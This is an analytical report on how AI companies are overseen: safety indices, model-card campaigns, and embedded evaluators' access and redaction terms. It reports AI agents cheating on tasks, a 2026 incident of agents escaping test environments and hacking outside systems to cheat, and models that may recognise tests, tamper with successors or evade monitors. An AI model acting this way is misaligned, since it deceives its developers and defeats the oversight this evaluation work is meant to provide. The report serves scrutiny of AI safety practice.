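The same thing happens in the Safety Index, where xAI finished behind the Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai overall, even though it got a D- on risk assessment and they both got an F. Some of the indicators are also questionable, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could test its models very well and still oppose such a ban. If the experts weighted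 these two indicators the same as the others in their area, the two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade, so they probably don't distort the ranking much. But the experts chose their own weights, which readers can't check.

A more serious worry is that companies can earn points through paperwork. The transparency index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are safe. It also rewards effort. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because companies writing their own reports revealed information that nobody else could have found, which benefits the public. Secretive companies may also be less likely to take part. On six indicators that outsiders could check without the company's help, the gap was much smaller, at 4.6 points to 3.5.

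The Future of Life Institute tries to grade what companies do, but its experts mostly have to rely on what companies publish. The institute admits that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The experts can sometimes correct for this using news reports. For instance, they thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They have no similar way to check a biology test that Meta ran in private.

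Testing the models directly gets around some of this. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, described a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, run by the security startup Gray Swan. Gray Swan counted how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, which reverses their order in the Safety Index. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, a difference that a single grade for Google would hide. Cheating is only one kind of bad behaviour, though, and a model that never cheats could still give good advice on making a pathogen.

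### Whether companies improve after a poor score

Some evidence suggests that outside groups can get companies to disclose more by scoring their transparency, at least for a while. Between the first transparency index in October 2023 and the second in May 2024, the average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of the rise came from information that companies hadn't published before, on about 17 indicators each. Cooperation then fell, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy.

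Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Those customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, so they have reason to ask questions about it. If this is right, the risk of embarrassment can keep a large developer from ranking near the bottom, but it will reach the top only if its customers demand more information.

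Outside groups have had their clearest success on a narrow issue, getting companies to disclose how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index.

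The Safety Index is harder to credit with improvements. In its first edition in 2024, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. All four now have higher grades. But the institute notes that companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe, and that Meta's attitude to risk shifted after a change of leadership. Either could explain the better grades. xAI, however, fell from fourth place to seventh and did not answer the survey.

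### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card

An index comes out once or twice a year and covers many issues at once, whereas a campaign can press a company on one omission while people still care about the model. The best-known such campaign concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would report on every significant new model they released to the public, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. According to Fortune (2025), it also agreed to disclose whether outsiders such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing.

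On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use. It promoted the model's benchmark scores but published nothing about safety testing. PauseAI, a campaign group, later compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental", a weak excuse for a model already open to the public. On 9 April, Fortune reported the missing card as an apparent breach of Google's promises. Google published the card about a week later, three weeks after releasing the model. It was six pages long, and one AI governance expert called it "meager".

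PauseAI's UK members then emailed their MPs, and 60 parliamentarians from several parties published an open letter on 29 August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They asked Google to set a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on future models.

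A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it, so the institute's checks couldn't have influenced the decision to release it.

Google has a reasonable defence on the White House promise, which didn't explicitly require a report on the day of release. Transformer accepts that Google may not have technically broken it, but points out that for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. Google's record on its 2024 promise to disclose government involvement is harder to defend, because reporters asked about that involvement directly and Google didn't tell them.

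OpenAI and Meta disclosed less than Google that spring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4. But Google DeepMind was a natural target for a letter from British politicians because its headquarters are in London.

It isn't clear that the campaign changed Google's behaviour. In the transparency index that December, which scored Gemini 2.5, Google got no point for publishing risk results at release. Google kept publishing model cards, and by summer 2026, after several more Gemini releases, the Safety Index panel rated them slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's but far more detailed than everyone else's. The panel also noted that Google had "no formal audit". But its grades don't separate how detailed a card is from how promptly it appears,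 and the parliamentarians were mainly asking for promptness.

### Checking releases against promises

Some watchdogs routinely compare a developer's safety framework with the system card for each new model, looking for anything the framework requires that is missing from the card.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, one of these watchdogs, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

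OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes some safeguards the company had added, including training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitoring for suspicious activity and sending high-risk traffic to a weaker model. These mainly protect against people who misuse the model, but The Midas Project was asking about protections against a model that misbehaves on its own.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to that card, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. This defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacks that autonomy.

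OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its interpretation openly when it released the model. But it wrote an unclear rule, then interpreted it in the same document it used to justify releasing a model under that rule. Someone who read only the framework could easily have expected more safeguards than OpenAI provided.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so a watchdog has much less to hold them to. This gives companies a reason to promise little. An index partly offsets that because companies without a framework lose marks.

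Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but now says only that it would consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. A watchdog that compared a new Claude model with the current policy might find no breach, so it has to keep old versions of the policy and report what changed.

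Exposing what companies leave out takes steady work, and few people are doing it. The Future of Life Institute counts the trackers AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims among the most comprehensive efforts. One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, built both, and as of July 2026 he hadn't updated either since September 2025.

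## What access and publishing rights do outside evaluators seek, and what have they got?

Outside groups that work from published documents can't see a company's internal files. Some evaluators therefore want to work inside the companies, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few of them in. Anthropic gave its main evaluator roughly the access that evaluators had asked for. OpenAI's terms are much narrower and fall short of what its chief executive had promised.

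### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a company's coding agent cheats on hard tasks and hides it. How much the evaluator can find out depends on what the company lets them see:

| Access | What the evaluator could learn |
|---|---|
| The public product | How often the agent cheats on tasks the evaluator invents |
| The model's raw reasoning, with safeguards off | Whether the agent planned to cheat, if it wrote the plan down |
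| The model's internal computations | Signs that it recognised a test or was hiding something, where researchers have tools to detect this |
| Training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | When the cheating started and whether training rewarded it |
| Monitoring systems and logs of the company's own use | Whether the agent cheated on real work and whether anyone caught it |
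| Conversations with staff | Whether someone raised the problem and what happened next |
| Internal risk reports | What the company knew when it released the model |

Outside testers have often had access only to the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its public release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

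Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, which it says arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* describes it as one of several reported cases in summer 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat. Apollo stands to gain if companies accept its argument, but the incident does support it, because an evaluator who received the finished model months later would have been too late to prevent anything.

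OpenAI has already gone a little further than this with some testers, supporting outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. But those testers mostly studied what the model could do, and would have learned little about how OpenAI supervised its own agents.

Access to internal records can also change how outsiders should read a company's public statements. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, a research nonprofit, also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator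 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but readers with only the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

In November, METR published its own conclusion in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement is fairly modest, but it concerns the point at which a company should start to worry, and METR could hardly have reached its view from the public report.

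### The terms evaluators asked for

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on what such promises should include, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed too, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want for themselves. It has five conditions:

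- Evaluators must be independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could sway their judgement. Frontier developers must not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
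- Evaluators must be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms they work under. Companies must limit non-disclosure agreements so that this is possible.
- Companies must not retaliate when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if the company is unhappy.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. That includes systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff, with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

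The transparency condition lets a company remove material from a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety, and the company must do so within a limited time. The intellectual property exception is the weak point, because a company could use it to remove an embarrassing finding. For example, if an evaluator found that a company's training methods had taught a model to cheat, the company could claim that those methods are valuable secrets.

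The signatories also want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards. An evaluator normally deals with the staff whose work it is examining, who may be reluctant to pass on bad news. Directors can question the chief executive, delay a release, and hear evidence that is too sensitive to publish. But they answer to the company, so a private warning to the board is a poor substitute for a public one.

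Evaluators who work from outside a company also need minimum terms. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations generally. Evaluators can also use it to document the conditions they worked under, which readers most need to know when the evaluators find no problem. The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of terms that should be standardised and enforced, and cites early use by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. It also acknowledges that evaluators need far more than these minimum conditions to be effective.

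### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Limits on publication |
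|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; special rules cover what staff say |
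| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |
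| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

The biggest difference is in access. METR's team can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This is very close to the letter's fifth condition, which makes the same comparison. Anthropic also gave the team work devices and desks.

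OpenAI gives each evaluator access only for an agreed purpose. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also run some of their own tests and ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

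OpenAI limited the first phase of METR's work to a single reinforcement learning run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and can repeat and revise its experiments, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some results over others, so it is a natural place to look for bad habits that training has encouraged. The restriction will matter most if the worst problem is in a different run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of the company's monitors.

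### Redactions, delays and vetoes

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A company that can't block a report may still be able to remove important parts of it. When METR reviewed the August risk report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is much broader than the letter's five protected interests, though the two organisations may have agreed to it before they announced the embedding arrangement. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers would at least know that there was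 a gap and roughly how much it mattered.

Transluce has a similar right at OpenAI. It needs this right because OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request cuts to intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover nearly all of the evidence, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it essential to the agreement. Apollo has also disclosed that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

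OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff is stranger. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. The rule is defensible because an engineer may be wrong, and one person's recollection is weak evidence for a public accusation. But some of the most useful things staff tell an evaluator were never written down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something is missing, but not that a monitor was off. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the letter's demand that companies encourage evaluators to report disagreements with staff.

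Transluce agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, which looks like the most damaging restriction. If it found that such a model had deceived its overseers, it could tell OpenAI and the relevant board committee, but not the public. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the ban covers much of what outsiders most want to know. Apollo doesn't appear to be under the same ban, since one of its two planned reports will deal partly with internal use.

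Companies also want time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. The November protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for "responsible disclosure periods", and OpenAI can request delays. A delay is reasonable if an evaluator finds a way around a monitor, because publishing it straight away could help someone use it. It is less reasonable for a conclusion such as "the company's tests for deception are poor", which gives an attacker very little. Delayed reports can also become outdated because models change so quickly. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months, so a report published a few months late could describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

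### Boards, rival views and retaliation

OpenAI does best on contact with the board. Transluce first takes a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at the company, and can then escalate it to executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't work, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted report, so OpenAI's staff can't keep a bad result from the people who oversee them. The arrangement still falls slightly short of the "prompt and unfiltered" contact in the letter, because disputes go to the company first.

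OpenAI also chose four evaluators, which nominally meets the demand for several organisations with different expertise. But they mostly study separate subjects, so readers won't get four opinions on one question. Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping, because both will look for misbehaviour that arose in training. All four work on alignment, roughly whether a model does what its developers intend, or on closely related safeguards. None of the assignments covers the kind of discrimination the National Fair Housing Alliance worries about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR works with both companies, which may help it compare them but makes the public rather dependent on one nonprofit.

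The most visible difference in independence is money. Like METR in its risk assessments, Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing power and supplies the devices. Goodfire's work seems to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which is fair, since its assessment is mainly for the company's own researchers. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as the same kind of check. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but a company could also use this power to keep out a critic.

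The announced terms are weakest on protection from retaliation. Transluce lists a route for complaints, but no protection from lawsuits and no rule on when OpenAI may end the pilot. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, so it can't punish it by cutting a fee, but it can refuse further access. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, and the two sides haven't settled the details, which gives Transluce some reason to soften any criticism of OpenAI.

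### Whether access amounts to oversight

The public may learn little even when a company gives evaluators plenty of access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that evaluators produce useful results once they are inside a company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Embedded evaluators' work is especially hard to repeat. If six people study confidential logs on company hardware, another team can't repeat the work unless the company lets it in too.

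Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence, and readers can't redo METR's calculation from the private records. But the public learned that "less than two" was a misleading way to describe the 1.97 figure, and that an informed outsider disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. I count this as evidence, though weaker than the underlying data, because its value depends on how far readers trust METR.

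In its reply, Anthropic cites misuse and commercial sensitivity, the usual reasons for secrecy. It wants evaluators to see the material it can't publish and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This is a good argument for using evaluators rather than publishing everything, but a weaker one for letting the company decide what evaluators must leave out. An independent referee could settle disputes over redactions, and Anthropic doesn't explain why it should make the final decision itself.

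The other big objection is that a company can take back what it gave voluntarily. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejected the comparison a few days later in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point seems correct to me, and more access wouldn't fix it. A bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a harsh report, and the supervisor can use legal powers if the bank refuses to cooperate. METR can publish, and it can complain publicly if Anthropic cuts off its access.

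A public complaint may matter a lot to a company that has just advertised its openness. But instead of revoking access partway through an evaluation, a company could let the evaluation end and offer worse terms next time, which would attract much less attention. It might not have long to wait, since the assessment window for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was only a month and Transluce's pilot will last six weeks.

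So far, OpenAI has offered less than Altman promised. Many AI safety researchers told reporters that the programme falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. Altman said at a conference that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", which doesn't explain why the evaluators have less access than he had announced. Transluce offers the best defence, describing its pilot as a first step towards broader and deeper access. If OpenAI provides that access in early 2027, the narrow start will look like ordinary caution about letting outsiders into a sensitive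 workplace.

The letter's signatories call embedding a complement to wider public transparency and to access for other researchers, and Transluce says much the same of its own work. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency who also signed the letter, wants evaluators to have real authority. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that Congress should authorise a self-regulatory organisation for the industry, with power to certify and fund evaluators, respond to incidents and enforce standards. He also wants AI companies to finance evaluators through an independent nonprofit grantmaker. Evaluators could then turn to the organisation if a company refused them access, and would be less afraid of antagonising the company.

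### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. They test publicly available products, and companies can penalize them for it. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but a safety researcher may need to do this. The image generator Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

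In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) for this work. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

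Both promises matter, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose months of work if the company suspends their account. The legal promise is easier to make because a company can judge afterwards whether someone acted in good faith, as many companies already do for people who report ordinary security flaws. The technical promise is harder because an automated system can't easily distinguish a biosecurity researcher asking about viruses from someone who wants to make a virus. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance. That would help, but a small consumer group might find it harder to get approval than a famous laboratory.

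Researchers also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that restricts getting around digital locks, so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' problems came from account bans and terms of service rather than from the rule on digital locks. That reasoning left the matter mainly to the companies or Congress.

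The campaign hadn't solved the problem by September 2026, when Nguyen still listed a safe harbour among the things independent evaluators need. The protection from lawsuits in the forum's letter covers embedded evaluators. The letter's signatories also want companies to give other researchers broader access, but they set no minimum terms for it.

A safe harbour would matter most to groups whose concerns are missing from the embedded programmes, because they can learn a lot by testing the public product. The fair housing groups, for instance, could check whether a model steers homebuyers to different areas by race without seeing its checkpoints, as long as they could ask it thousands of questions, some of them offensive, and keep their account. A safe harbour wouldn't let anyone see a training run or an internal risk report.

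## Are outside evaluators independent of the companies they test?

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies that host them, and METR has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. But neither can do embedded work without a company's permission, and many organisations that evaluate frontier AI have staff, friends or donors with ties to the industry. These ties don't prove that any particular result is wrong. They matter most when a company hides the evidence, because readers must then rely mostly on the evaluator's judgement.

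### Five kinds of pressure

A company that pays its evaluator can replace it with a more lenient one. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified the organisations behind 519 evaluations in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves, and some outside contributors to the rest received funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate. METR refuses payment, which avoids most of the pressure to be lenient. It does accept free model usage, which also supports its research and engineering, but losing that would probably hurt it much less than losing access to the models.

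An evaluator who owns shares in a company may lose money by criticising it. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is easy to follow, but operational independence is much harder to achieve because METR's team works at Anthropic's desks, on its devices, with data only Anthropic can provide.

Nonprofits that turn down company money need other donors, who may have stakes in AI themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up organisations calling themselves independent evaluators. He used AI extensively to compile the map and invites corrections, so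 individual links may be wrong. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also found that a small set of donors, companies and governments supplies much of the money.

Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies could grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* projects that this could come to $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients, but if some of the money reached evaluators, their budgets would depend partly on the value of a company they test.

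People also move between companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and has worked for the charity Longview Philanthropy. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that it would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

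Finally, evaluators want companies to invite them back. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that refusing fees doesn't remove this pressure, because METR still needs the companies' goodwill to test unreleased models.

### The gaps in AEF-1

Evaluators themselves wrote AEF-1, the best-known set of rules on these conflicts. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. People involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to the standard after his first essay in November 2026, but he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that it ignores safeguards that are routine in medicine and science.

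His first target is employment. AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. That leaves out someone who quit last month, has just finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past ties:

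- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show his old job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The PNAS rule would probably have required disclosure in both cases. Hewitt's case is more awkward because he had worked on the same model for its developer.

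Bak-Coleman says that people with such ties could "still be considered independent". This is partly right. AEF-1 also has a general requirement that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer is plainly a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would break this requirement even after answering the employment question truthfully. But people tend to answer only the questions on a form, and evaluators are badly placed to judge which of their own ties are relevant. The requirement is also only to disclose, so an evaluator who admits to a job offer can carry on with the evaluation.

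Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 treats competitors. Under AEF-1, the developer under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but the rule doesn't mention the developer's competitors. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator that tests OpenAI, although Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that Anthropic held.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter policy, which covers ties to any company whose drug or device competes with one that a document discusses. A panelist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The forum has moved partway toward this policy since it published AEF-1. In a September 2026 open letter, it said that frontier developers shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators. That rule would cover rivals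 of the company being tested, but the letter isn't part of the standard.

Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then leaves the company to found an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is testing the company, his sister offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. That fits the wording he quotes, because the rule on relatives' shares covers spouses and dependants, and the man no longer works for the company. He would still have a general duty to disclose his conflicts, but he could answer every specific question without lying and persuade himself that he had done enough.

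Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general duty might cover these stakes, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own, so the standard would have to require it to ask. The last complaint, that evaluators depend on companies for future access, is harder to address. Every embedded evaluator has this conflict, so disclosing it tells readers little they couldn't have guessed, and a checklist can't make a company invite back an evaluator that criticized it.

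### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR used about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for this, so METR doesn't appear to have hidden it.

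METR accurately answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, since the evaluator didn't work for Anthropic yet. METR also disclosed the talks, which seems to have met the general requirement. The standard is therefore mainly at fault, because it lets someone assess a company while negotiating with it.

METR's own policy is stricter. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person involved contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. I think many would if the person had helped decide the main conclusions, and far fewer if they had only tidied up data. Under a rule like the cardiologists', the evaluator could have explained the evidence to colleagues but not helped decide the conclusions. METR could also have taken the evaluator off the project when the talks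 began, though that might have seriously hurt such a small team.

The conflict matters more because the assessment involved so much judgement. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other versions of that analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have favoured some of these methods without making anything up.

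It is unclear which estimate Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so rapid progress might have impressed investors, but slower progress would have made its safety claims easier to defend. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting the estimate up or down.

Readers can't redo the analysis either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers had to trust METR's reading of ambiguous evidence, where a conflict of interest can do harm.

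There is no sign that the talks changed the result. On the same day, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over whether the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, about a year and a half before OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Goodfire and OpenAI publicly announced these arrangements themselves. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman leaves open whether Anthropic still holds its stake.

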